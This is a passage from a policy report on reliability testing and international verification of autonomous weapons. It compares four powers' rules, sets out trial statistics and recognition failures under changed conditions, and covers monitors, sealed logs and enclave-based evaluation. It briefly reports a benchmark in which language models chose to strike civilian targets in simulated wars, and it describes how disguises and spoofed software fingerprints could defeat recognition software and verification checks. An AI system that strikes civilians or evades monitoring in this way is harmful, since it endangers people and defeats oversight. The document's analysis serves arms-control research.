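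The bill had not become law by mid-September. POGO reported then that the House had passed its own version and the Senate had failed to bring the committee's version to the floor. Writing the review into law would matter because a defence secretary can change a directive with a memo, as the Pentagon did when it abandoned its limit on cluster munition failures.

### Britain

Britain's defence ministry published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers all the ministry's AI, from office software to weapons, and sets rules for each stage of a system's life, including testing. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer who answers for its responsible use of AI. Teams must assess the ethical risks of a project and refer the most serious ones to a higher level.

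The British policy builds on five principles from 2022. One of them, reliability, requires AI to perform within acceptable limits and requires teams to keep reviewing and testing those limits as a system learns or moves to a new setting. This is similar to the American rule on retesting. But neither document specifies how many errors are acceptable, and Britain has no published equivalent of the two senior American reviews for autonomous weapons.

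Britain has regulators inside the defence ministry for the safety of aircraft and explosives, but it has announced none for how well weapons recognise targets. It also does not publish its legal reviews of new weapons.

### China

In July 2022 China gave the CCW's expert group a paper that divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately and, by learning, evolves beyond what humans expected. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as humans keep control and can suspend it at any time, and it should be reliable and comply with the laws of war.

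If a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, almost no weapon would qualify. Commanders would not want a weapon that they could not stop and that might teach itself new behaviour, so giving it up is more a safety measure for their own side than a restraint. The description of acceptable weapons is more useful for a standard, because testers could check whether an operator can suspend a weapon in flight.

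China has an extensive system of military standards, called GJB. It includes the fuze standard GJB 373; GJB 900, which rates hazards by severity and probability as the American standard does; and GJB 9001, which adapts ISO's quality management standard for defence suppliers. The similarity shows that rivals can end up with compatible engineering methods without negotiating them.

Little is publicly known about how China tests military AI. In February 2022 its armed forces issued regulations on testing equipment, and state media described a sequence of performance tests, operational trials and in-service assessments. The government has not released the full text. Chinese committees publish civilian standards for testing AI, but no national military standard (GJB) on testing autonomous weapons is publicly available.

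### Russia

Russia's defence ministry approved a concept for developing and using weapons with AI in July 2022, and later circulated it in the CCW talks. It commits the armed forces to human control and responsibility. A separate 2022 Russian paper to the expert group lists ways to keep control, including more reliable systems, limits on the types of target, limits on time, area and scale, the ability to intervene and deactivate, and tests in realistic conditions. On paper, this is close to the American directive. But according to the Russian paper, each state should decide for itself how to exercise control, which would leave other states no basis for saying that Russia had done too little.

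Russia also has civilian national standards for AI and robots, which carry the prefix GOST R. One from 2020, GOST R 59276, describes ways to establish trust in AI systems, and others adopt ISO's vocabulary for robots. Russia does not publish most of its military standards, which carry the prefix GOST RV.

One case suggests that Russia may adopt a weapon despite poor trial results. In 2018 a researcher from a defence ministry institute told a conference that during trials of the Uran-9, an armed ground robot, in Syria, operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Its gun had also fired late or failed, and its sensors had a much shorter range than expected. Russia still adopted the robot for service. Its engineers may have fixed the faults first, but no published test shows that they did.

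Ukraine lets arms companies test their weapons at the front. Under a scheme launched in 2025 by its defence technology agency, Brave1, foreign firms can send in weapons and train soldiers online, and Ukrainian units then use the weapons and report back. This tests the weapons in real combat, but the reports go to the companies, and troops under fire can more easily tell that a drone missed than whether it hit a civilian.

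### Comparing the four powers

In the table, "documented" means the government has published a rule for its own forces. "Asserted" means it has made a claim or promise, for example in a diplomatic paper, without publishing a rule to support it.

| | United States | Britain | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic testing | Documented, with adaptive enemies | Documented in general terms | Asserted | Asserted |
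| Independent review | Documented: senior officials, and the test office for listed programmes | Documented for aircraft and explosives safety; unknown for targeting | Unknown | Unknown |
| Retesting after updates | Documented | Documented, as regular review | Unknown for software; checks in service asserted | Unknown |
| Means to deactivate | Documented | Asserted, in the Political Declaration of 2023 | Asserted | Asserted |
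| Publication | Rules public; links to test reports removed in 2026 | Policy public; weapon test results not | Diplomatic papers and some standards | Diplomatic papers and civilian standards |

Even "documented" refers only to what a rule requires. Outsiders cannot check how thoroughly any of the four militaries tested a particular autonomous weapon.

### Where a shared standard could start

All four governments say that they test weapons realistically and that humans should be able to stop them. They also accept legal reviews: Britain, China and Russia are parties to the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that requires states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful, and the American directive requires such a check too. Assaad and Hepworth (2025) argue in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI* that standards can be a useful interim substitute where laws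 and policies do not yet exist. The paper, written for an expert commission that the Dutch government set up, recommends testing each platform alone and then the whole network, because a drone that works by itself can fail once it exchanges data with others.

A standard for stopping a weapon would be the easiest to agree on. Jamming can cut the link to a remote off switch, as it did for the fictional drone operator in the European Defence Agency's paper, so the switch is not enough. The American directive and the Russian list both include limits on time and area, which a weapon can apply without a radio signal. Testers could jam the link, wait for the time to run out, and record whether the weapon stopped attacking. This result would be much easier to interpret than a rate of mistaken targets, and each military would benefit because a weapon that does not stop may hit its own side's troops.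 Agreeing on the time limit would be harder, since an army that wants drones to hunt for hours would resist a limit of minutes.

The four could also adopt a common format for recording trials, covering the software version, the terrain and weather, the countermeasures, and every attack on an unintended target. This is a coordination rule, and each government could keep its completed records secret. They would find it harder to agree on how much testing an update requires. The American directive requires "appropriate" tests of any change made after the first operational trials but doesn't specify how many, and the other three have published nothing more precise.

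The four powers' testing rules have little in common on error rates, outside review or publication. None has published a maximum rate of mistaken targets, and none lets a body outside its own government approve its weapons. The United States was the most open about test results until July 2026, but a standard that required publication would now require it, like China and Russia, to reverse its policy.

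## Can the reliability of an autonomous weapon be measured well enough to set a standard?

To publish a maximum rate of mistaken targets, a government would need a way to show that a weapon stays below it. Testers can show this for failure rates of around 1% in controlled conditions, and for lower rates at a rapidly rising cost. They cannot yet show it for combat, where many conditions are new to the weapon and an enemy is trying to make it fail.

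### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose that a weapon works properly with probability *R* in each trial, and that no trial affects the next. The chance that it works *n* times in a row is then *Rⁿ*. Testers usually want a weapon that falls short of the required *R* to have at most a 5% chance of passing by luck, which statisticians call 95% confidence (*C* = 0.95). They therefore set *Rⁿ* equal to 1 − *C* and solve for the number of trials, where ln is the natural logarithm:

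*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

The table shows what this means at 95% confidence. The cost column assumes $10,000 per trial, which would be cheap for anything larger than a small drone.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $3 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $30 million |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | $30 billion |

As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed is three divided by the failure rate. A large weapons programme could afford the trials in the first row and perhaps those in the second. The third row gives the limit for fuzes, and engineers rely on fault trees for them because that many trials would cost too much.

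The 299-trial rule is good at rejecting unreliable weapons but also rejects many reliable ones. The next table compares it with a rule that allows one failure and requires 473 trials for the same confidence.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing 299 trials with no failures | Chance of passing 473 trials with at most one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
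| 2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A rule that allows no failures in testing would reject about a quarter of weapons that fail only 0.1% of the time, a tenth of the 1% limit. Allowing one failure cuts that share to 8% but requires 174 more trials. A maker could also exploit the rule by repeating the test. A weapon at the 1% limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so it has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A standard would therefore have to require firms to report every attempt.

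Software engineers have known this formula for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, applied the same reasoning to aircraft computers that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one computer to that standard would take more than a million years, and testing 10,000 at once would take 114 years. The paper also examined whether fixing bugs during the test would help. In one program, the trend suggested that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the goal, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

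*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) derives a rule for predicting a system's reliability when nothing is known about it except its test record. Under this rule, even long experience supports only modest predictions. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, and about a 9% chance of running for another 10,000.

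These results are less discouraging for weapons than for airliners. Littlewood and Strigini point out that military systems often have looser safety requirements than similar civil systems, because armed forces accept complex technology that protects them from the enemy. Testing could verify a limit of one mistaken target in 100 or 1,000, provided that the trials resembled combat, testers could tell a success from a failure, and the weapon in service was the one they had tested.

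### When conditions change

Suppose a weapon fails 1% of the time in the conditions on the test range, but 30% of the situations it meets in war are different, and it fails 10% of the time in those. Its failure rate in war is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. More trials on the same range would not reveal the difference. Even if the weapon never failed in the tested conditions, it would still fail 3% of the time in war.

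Experiments with radar images suggest that the real gap can be much larger. For over 25 years, engineers have compared target-recognition software on MSTAR, an American set of radar images of ten military vehicles, and the best software now scores about 99%. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in every image and trained a modern network on the thin frame of ground that was left. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because it had learned that certain patches of ground went with certain vehicles. It scored 98.5% on images that showed only the vehicle, so it could also recognise the vehicles themselves, but the usual 99% score does not show how much it depended on the ground.

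Shaya then used a newer and harder set of images, covering 40 types of civilian vehicle. A network trained on vehicles in two simple landscapes, sandstone and bare soil, scored 96.8% on new images from those landscapes but 22.8% on images from a city, a factory and woodland. Hiding the background raised the score in the unfamiliar landscapes to 30.8%, so the background had been causing some of the errors there. Networks trained on images from a single downward radar angle scored 83–89% at that angle, but averaged 57% when the angle differed by 15 degrees, 39% when it differed by 30 degrees and 26% when it differed by 45 degrees.

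Testing only in familiar conditions can also lead a buyer to reject the product that works best elsewhere. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the paper that introduced the newer images, compared ten recognition methods. The method that did best in familiar conditions scored 96.4% there but 19.5% in new landscapes, while the method that did best in new landscapes scored 33.6% there and 89.1% in familiar conditions.

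Cameras have similar problems. TNO, a Dutch research institute, has tested recognition software on military vehicles in several recent studies:

- Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, ran one classifier on 289 images from three videos filmed in Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third, depending on the quality of the footage.
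- With partners that included the arms makers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, tried publicly available detectors on 3,316 new frames from France and Norway. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles. The best scored 29.3 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed objects with false alarms. On a stricter version of the measure, none reached 10 for small objects seen from the air, which are what a drone mostly sees.
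- van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, added artificial rain, snow and obstructions to pictures of 18 kinds of military vehicle. Retraining the last layer of a network on a few military images raised its accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0%. In snow, averaged over every density from none to total, the two versions did about equally badly, at roughly 30% and 32%.

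None of these systems was a finished weapon. Most were public models with little or no training on military images, and the Ukrainian sample was small. A weapon maker with years of varied footage would probably see smaller drops in accuracy. But the experiments show that accuracy in one setting does not reliably predict accuracy in another, and nobody can calculate the size of the drop in advance.

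Enemies make this worse because they choose the conditions. In the earlier example, an enemy who learned which 30% of situations were untested could try to fight only in those, and the failure rate would rise from 3.7% towards 10%.

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, tested whether drone boats could use such deception against the cameras that guard a port. Digitally added patterns on the hull hid the boat from the software in up to 29% of attempts, but in 420 set-ups they never caused the software to label a hostile boat as harmless. A physical disguise could do that without any knowledge of the software, and Houthi forces in Yemen have already attacked ships with boats made to look like fishing craft. An autonomous weapon would face similar tricks, such as a tank disguised as a lorry. If the weapon's makers responded by loosening its definition of a tank, it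 would hit more real lorries.

None of these experiments included electronic jamming, which *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists among the kinds of interference that radar recognition must withstand.

Testers can respond by testing each combination of conditions separately. Four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather and three enemy countermeasures make 48 combinations, and 299 trials in each would come to 14,352. This is expensive but possible, especially for small, reusable drones. The trials would still cover only the conditions the testers thought of. Alblas and colleagues consider it infeasible to test an image classifier on every possible input. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, engineers at a British firm, describe checking a system's intended operating conditions as "an open research question" in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*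 (2025).

### What counts as a failure

Testers need to know the right answer before they can count mistakes. For vehicles they usually do, because whether a tank on a test range is a T-72 is a matter of fact. But scores can still mislead. Liezenga and colleagues found that detectors sometimes scored lower because the box they drew around a tank left out the gun barrel, although a soldier would only care that they had found the tank. They conclude that what counts as reasonable performance is an open question and depends on the situation.

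When the target is a person, testers may have no agreed correct answer to score the weapon against. The law of war protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting, and it protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. A man with a rifle may be a fighter, a policeman or a shepherd. Lawyers disagree about whether a farmer who plants a bomb at night is still a lawful target the next afternoon. Testers could stage scenes with actors, but they would be scoring the software against one government's view of the law, and two governments could record different failure rates from the same trial.

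Benchmarks usually avoid the difficulty by counting only clear cases. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) placed language models in simulated wars and counted how often they chose to strike purely civilian targets. Gemini 2.5 did so about a quarter as often as Llama 3.1, although the margin of error ran from a tenth to three-quarters. A standard could use a count like this as a minimum requirement, but it would not cover how much harm to civilians is excessive when the target is military, which commanders must judge constantly.

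A failure rate also depends on what testers divide by. Suppose a drone recognises 90% of tanks and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. If it flies over 100 tanks and 900 civilian vehicles, it will pick out 90 tanks and nine civilian vehicles, so about one in 11 of its targets will be a mistake. If the same drone flies over ten tanks and 990 civilian vehicles, it will pick out nine tanks and about ten civilian vehicles, so more than half of its targets will be mistakes. A standard should therefore set the error rate per civilian vehicle encountered, and commanders would have to work out what share of targets would be mistakes given the traffic on a particular road.

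An average error rate can also hide a pattern. Two weapons might each misidentify 1% of civilian vehicles, but one might err at random while the other attacks almost every ambulance. The British engineers list this kind of bias separately from accuracy, along with how much a system's answer varies when it receives the same input twice and how much it changes when the input changes slightly. Checking ambulances separately would take another 299 trials for each set of conditions.

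### Swarms, updates and simulators

The formula assumes that trials are independent, but drones that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes. Consider 100 drones that each have a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that ten or more err on the same mission is less than one in a million. If instead any decoy that fools one drone fools them all, there is a 1% chance that all 100 attack the decoy. Both swarms average one mistake per mission, so a limit on the average rate would not distinguish a swarm that makes occasional errors from one that could destroy a convoy of buses.

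Trials also provide weaker evidence when failures are dependent. If testers fly 299 identical drones past the same decoy on the same afternoon, they learn little more than they would from one flight. Buying software from different firms helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task, and the programs still failed on many of the same inputs, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

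Updates create a different problem, because a failure-free run of 299 trials is evidence about only one version of the software. A repair can introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. A firm that updated its software every two weeks, to keep pace with drone tactics like those in Ukraine, would need 7,774 trials a year to repeat the basic test after each update. A standard might instead require a short test after small updates and a full one after large ones, but it would have to define a small update. NATO is still negotiating that definition for its own test badge.

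*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 testing practices to see whether they suit AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps with little supervision. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a network of such agents to search intelligence and offer commanders options. An agent that remembers earlier tasks is no longer quite the system that testers examined, even if nobody has updated its software. Errors can also build up, since each step uses the result of the one before. If every step is right 99% of the time and any mistake spoils the result, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time. The paper recommends setting conditions under which test results expire and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

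Simulators allow many more trials, since a computer can run millions of flights. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier work, Littlewood and Strigini accept that faster computers have made very long tests feasible, but say the main doubt then becomes whether the simulator, and the program that decides if each answer was right, can be trusted. A simulator will not include a decoy that its builders did not think of. *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests* (2014) makes the general point that "only testing validates our understanding of the real world".

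Testers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of field trials. If it predicts a 2% failure rate in fog and the real figure is 9%, they know not to rely on it for fog. A standard could require this check, and using a checked simulator would take fewer field trials than field testing alone. But the simulator would remain unproven for rare events, because nobody has enough field data on them to compare.

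### Answers from safety engineering

Engineers who cannot measure a very low failure rate have most often used process standards to show that a system is safe. A process standard sets how the maker must work, as DO-178C largely does for aircraft software, while a product standard sets how the product must perform, as EN 1078 does for bicycle helmets. Process standards suit software that changes often, because they cover each update without a new round of trials. But they support only weak conclusions about the finished product. On the simplest assumptions, a method that has worked in all ten of its past projects has an 11 in 12 chance of working in the next, according to a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use.

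Two decades later they found "little hard evidence" that the recommended practices work. Users of IEC 61508, the main international standard for the safety of electronic control systems, still disagreed about what following it showed about reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but includes the caveat that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. A certificate that a drone maker follows good practice would therefore help identify careless firms, but it could not replace an error rate.

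Some safety engineers think that failure probabilities for software do more harm than good, because people may believe numbers nobody can support. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone quantifies it, and that a calculation is useful if it shows how little testers know. They also reject the idea that one numerical limit applies to all software. A British overview of defence research, *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), judged the methods "highly unlikely to be mandated in a standard" because they do not suit every program. That objection is weaker for a standard that covers a single kind of weapon with a well-defined task.

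A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Kapusta and colleagues proposed one for each Pentagon programme. Its main benefit is that it exposes assumptions, such as the one buyers of the M85 bomblet in effect made, that a test on Norwegian gravel applies to an olive grove. Richard and colleagues conclude that evidence cannot at present support a broad claim that an AI agent is reliable, but could support narrower claims, such as that it keeps within a defined mission. The drawback for a standard is that a person has to judge whether the argument is convincing, and competent reviewers can disagree.

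Run-time monitors are simpler systems that check the main one while it operates. Reifschneider designed one for port defence that compares what a boat looks like with how it moves. If the camera identifies a pleasure boat but radar shows it heading for the port unusually fast, the monitor raises an alarm. In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, it flagged 94–95% of the boats, while a check on speed alone flagged 12%. Using both checks, it also flagged 4.9% of harmless boats and 12.3% of recreational ones. That false-alarm rate would be acceptable for calling a human operator but not for opening fire. An attacker can still get through by moving slowly, although from six nautical miles that takes at least 31 minutes. Reifschneider used recorded ship positions instead of real radar, so performance at sea could be worse.

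In an autonomous weapon, the equivalent of the separate lock that the American fuze boards look for would be a monitor that blocks an attack outside a certain area, after a certain time, or when two sensors disagree. A monitor is easier to test than the network it supervises because its rules are few and explicit, but it cannot tell whether a man with a rifle is a fighter or a shepherd.

Mathematical proof can cover some parts of a weapon completely. Engineers can prove that a program never sends a firing command when the reported position is outside the permitted area, whatever the neural network recommends. Johnson and Butler explain in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if designers plan for it, for instance by keeping the firing control small and separate. A proof covers a description of the system, not the world around it. If an enemy feeds the weapon false satellite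 signals, the program may work exactly as proved and still allow an attack in the wrong village. To prove that a network always recognises a bus, someone would first have to write a precise mathematical definition of a bus.

### Which properties could carry a number now

| Property | Could a standard set a numerical limit? |
|---|---|
| Accidental arming near the crew | Yes, and fuze standards already do |
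| Crashes per flight hour | Yes, and NATO's drone standard already does |
| Stopping at a time or area limit when the radio link fails | Yes, to about 1 failure in 1,000 by trials, with proof of the software behind it |
| Recognising listed vehicle types in listed conditions | Yes, to about 1 error in 100 for each set of conditions |
| Resisting decoys and jamming | Only for the decoys and jammers that testers used |
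| Mistaken targets in combat overall | No, because nobody knows how often untested conditions will occur |
| Large simultaneous errors by a swarm | No, because testers cannot yet measure how far the errors depend on each other |
| Telling fighters from civilians | No, because there is no agreed right answer to score against |

The rule on stopping, which the main military powers could agree on most easily, is also statistically the best candidate for a standard. Test results depend little on whether the background is sand or forest, and jamming is a test condition rather than an unknown. Testers should still report which navigation signals were available, because a weapon that has lost its position may not detect that it has left the permitted area.

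A standard for vehicle recognition could let governments set the pass mark and still require at least 299 independent trials in each set of conditions. It could also require separate error rates for civilian vehicles and protected vehicles such as ambulances, a test with the vehicles hidden to catch software that relies on the background, and a report of every attempt. A result might then be "at most 1% of civilian lorries mistaken for tanks, in daylight, on open ground, without decoys, for this software version". A commander could use that result if the weapon stayed switched off at night and in towns until someone had tested it in those conditions.

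## Could a rival state trust a certificate?

Suppose a government certifies that a drone mistakes at most 1% of civilian lorries for tanks in daylight, on open ground and without decoys. The government's own commanders can rely on the result because they know who ran the trials and which software their drones run. Officials in a rival state know neither. Before they treated the certificate as a reason to hold back their own weapons, they would want evidence that the test was sound, that the drones in service run the software that passed, and that commanders use them only in the conditions the test covered.

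### Why missiles are easier to check

During the Cold War, inspectors mostly checked objects. Warheads sat on missiles in silos or submarines, so each side could track the other's with satellites, inspections and shared flight data (BISI, *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*). *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes this work as a kind of accountancy in which inspectors control access to sites, track transfers and check the inventory.

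Even awkward cases in arms control had physical solutions. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, recount this case in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* and point out that AI has no equivalent measurement. Researchers can partly work out what a neural network has learned, but not well enough for experts to agree on whether it is safe.

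The same drone can require an operator's command for each attack or pick its own targets, depending on its software. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, called it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. Anyone checking a certificate would face the same problem, and the owner could load different software after an inspector had read the code. Satellites can show a missile launcher leaving its base but not an operator switching on a drone's autonomous mode.

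### The disclosure problem

Suppose the full test report shows the drone's error rate rising from 1% on a clear day to 9% in fog. A rival learns that the drone endangers civilians in fog, and that fog is a good time to move its own tanks. If the government leaves out the fog result, the rival has no reason to believe the report is complete.

The stated limits are just as sensitive. A rival must know them to judge whether commanders keep to them, but a list of approved conditions also shows where the weapon will probably stay switched off. For example, an enemy who knows that a drone must stop hunting after 20 minutes can hide until the time is up.

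Governments also have a reason to exaggerate how reliable their weapons are, since doing so may deter an attack. A rival will therefore discount a good score that is easy to publish. In 2026 the Pentagon removed links to 25 years of test reports, which suggests that governments tend to favor secrecy when it conflicts with openness.

### Ways to reveal less

A certifier could audit how a manufacturer tests its weapons without inspecting the weapons themselves. The audit would reveal almost nothing that an enemy could exploit, but it would provide little evidence about any particular drone. Auditors of private security companies, who had better access than a foreign auditor would get in an arms factory, have certified firms that lacked even a published complaints procedure.

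Governments could also publish their procedures for testing and legal review without the results, as Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest. The American directive already does part of this. A rival's engineers could then judge whether the method would work if testers followed it, for instance by checking whether it counts failed attempts. Published procedures also help insiders recognise and report skipped steps. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblower programmes as one of the few verification methods that need no new technology. But whether they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

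A neutral laboratory could see the results and publish only a pass or a fail, but rivals have seldom relied on outsiders this way. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) classified 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 cases. International bodies matter more when one state accuses another, and they carried out nine of the 13 inspections of that kind. The study came out of a short online research project, and it counts arrangements without measuring how well they worked. A laboratory would also have trouble with software, because the maker could send it a specially prepared drone.

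Rivals could instead watch each other's tests on reference tasks, which are standard scenes that both sides know in advance. The owner would not have to reveal how its weapon performs in secret scenarios. But a maker can train its software for a known scene, so a good score there is weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in a different landscape.

A test of whether a weapon stops when its radio link fails suits this arrangement much better. The owner could set a five-minute limit for the demonstration, so foreign observers would learn that the mechanism works without learning the limit used in war. They would still have only the owner's word that the drones in service have the same mechanism.

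### A hidden model and a hidden test

A recent experiment with civilian AI shows how two organisations can run a test without showing each other their secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google language model, on questions that Google never saw, while the evaluators never saw the model. The model and the questions went in encrypted form into a secure enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The enclave returned only the results.

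Each side could check what software the enclave was running before sending anything in. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a hash of the software. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can work back from the hash to the file. Each side compared the signed hash with the one it expected.

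Trask and colleagues, half of whom work for Google, list several gaps. Google could not replace all its proprietary code in time, so the evaluators could not inspect everything. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's own services signed and checked the fingerprint report. Outsiders could not rebuild the software exactly to confirm which code the fingerprint represented. The evaluators accepted these conditions because they were partners. A Russian ministry would hardly accept them for an American weapon, since the method protects its users only if the chipmaker and the computer's owner do not collude, and Washington could order both to collude.

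Military use would also bring back the disclosure problem. A rival that wrote the hidden questions could include pictures of its own decoys and learn from the score whether they fooled the software. The owner would therefore want a third party to write the test. The result would still cover only the recognition software, not how a drone would perform in smoke.

### Fingerprints and sealed logs

Gubrud and Altmann wanted a treaty that banned autonomous weapons but allowed remotely controlled ones. Since inspectors could not prove in advance that a drone lacked an autonomous mode, the two researchers proposed checking afterwards that a person had ordered each attack:

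1. The operator's console saves a record of the attack, including the video the operator saw, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and codes that identify the operator and the commander.
2. A "glass box" on the console, whose design is open to everyone, stores a hash of the record and the time of the order.
3. The console sends the hash to a second glass box on the weapon, which also records when the weapon fires. The order must come before the shot.
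4. Inspectors from a treaty body periodically collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
5. If someone disputes an attack, the body asks for that record and calculates the hash again. If the two codes differ, somebody has altered the record.

The collected codes are useless to an enemy because they contain no readable information. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, adds that the body could wait months to check a record, until it no longer mattered to the fighting, and could choose attacks to check at random as well as in response to accusations. Armed forces already record their drone attacks, so he expects the extra cost to be small.

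The same boxes could help to enforce a testing standard. Each record would have to include the fingerprint of the drone's software and the time and area limits set before launch, so that an examiner could compare them with the certificate. Random checks could be infrequent. If a state broke its limits in 50 attacks and the body examined 2% of all attacks, the body would have about a 64% chance of picking at least one violation. With only six violations, the chance would still be about 11%, roughly the level needed to keep a patient state honest in the earlier game between two rivals.

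A government could seal its test results in the same way, by publishing a hash now and opening the record after an accident. It would need to add a long random number to the record before hashing it. Otherwise a rival could calculate the hash of every plausible result, from 0 to 299 failures, and see which one matched.

Cheating is the weak point. A modified drone could report the fingerprint of the approved software while running another version, unless a chip that the rival trusts does the reporting. A state could also fly some drones without boxes. Altmann proposes that weapons that destroy themselves in an attack send their data to the console just beforehand, but this fails when the enemy jams the link, which is when armed forces most want autonomy. He acknowledges that nobody has studied cheating systematically.

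In wartime, an enemy that recovered a crashed drone might be able to check it without the other side's cooperation, by comparing the software in its memory with the registered fingerprint. Makers try to prevent this by encrypting or erasing the memory.

### Why most verification research covers large computers

Research on verifying AI agreements has grown quickly, but most of it is about the data centres that train and run the largest models. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks:

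- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, the chips' use of power
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

According to one paper, states could eventually verify rules on projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months, but the three technical layers need substantial research before they could withstand a determined cheat.

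Baker and colleagues exclude smaller projects, partly because checking them would intrude on ordinary computers, and they note that small models may be enough for narrow military uses. A network that recognises tanks is one such model, because it must run on a chip inside a drone. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also focuses on general-purpose AI. It assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars on evading the rules, and its verification methods include counting chips and rerunning a computation to confirm what a data centre did.

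*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) is more relevant to weapons. It describes a way to check, with little computation, that an output came from the stated model. Two models with sufficiently different outputs must also differ in their internal calculations, so an examiner can check a few random parts instead of all of them. This gives only approximate assurance, while a full cryptographic proof is exact. For a drone's outputs to be checked this way, it would have to save those calculations in flight and bring them back.

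| Approach | Was the test sound? | Is the tested software in service? | Do commanders keep to the limits? | What a rival could exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing the process | Weak evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Almost nothing |
| Publishing procedures | Only if testers follow them | No evidence | No evidence | Almost nothing |
| Neutral laboratory | Yes | Only for the drone it receives | No evidence | Little, unless staff leak results |
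| Witnessed reference tests | Yes, for those tasks | Only for the drone on the range | No evidence | A few results |
| Hidden model and test | Yes, for recognition software | Only if the drone reports a matching fingerprint | No evidence | The score |
| Fingerprints and sealed logs | No evidence | Yes, if the rival trusts the hardware | Partly, after the event | Almost nothing |

### UNIDIR's certification sketch

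In their 2020 report for UNIDIR, Persi Paoli and colleagues outlined a certification process for military AI. They had in mind software that advises commanders, but the outline would also fit weapons. It has five features, and they would help rivals to very different degrees:

- *Early contact with users*, so that the system meets a real need. This makes a better product, but a rival would see none of it.
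- *Adversarial testing*, in which a team plays the enemy and tries to fool the system. A rival would value this evidence most, and the owner would be least willing to share it.
- *Training for the whole chain of command*, so that officers understand what the system cannot do. Foreign observers might see signs of this at exercises, but not how officers would behave in a crisis.
- *A clear statement of permitted uses*. This would give a rival something to hold the owner to, at the cost of revealing the limits.
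- *Continuous certification* as the software and its surroundings change. This prevents an old certificate from covering a new version, but the rival then needs a new fingerprint after every update.

The sketch describes sensible practice inside one defence ministry, and an alliance could adopt it with few changes. It does not specify who would issue the certificate, which matters more to a rival than any of the five features. Persi Paoli and colleagues thought that verification of military AI would be hard to design without a binding treaty and that existing AI standards were too immature to support certificates.

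### The chemical weapons laboratories

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has built a system in which rival states accept one another's technical competence. It enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has 193 parties, and sends samples from inspections and alleged attacks to designated laboratories. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 laboratories in 24 countries, four of them temporarily suspended. Russia, China, the United States, Iran, India and Pakistan each have at least one, and many of the laboratories belong to armed forces.

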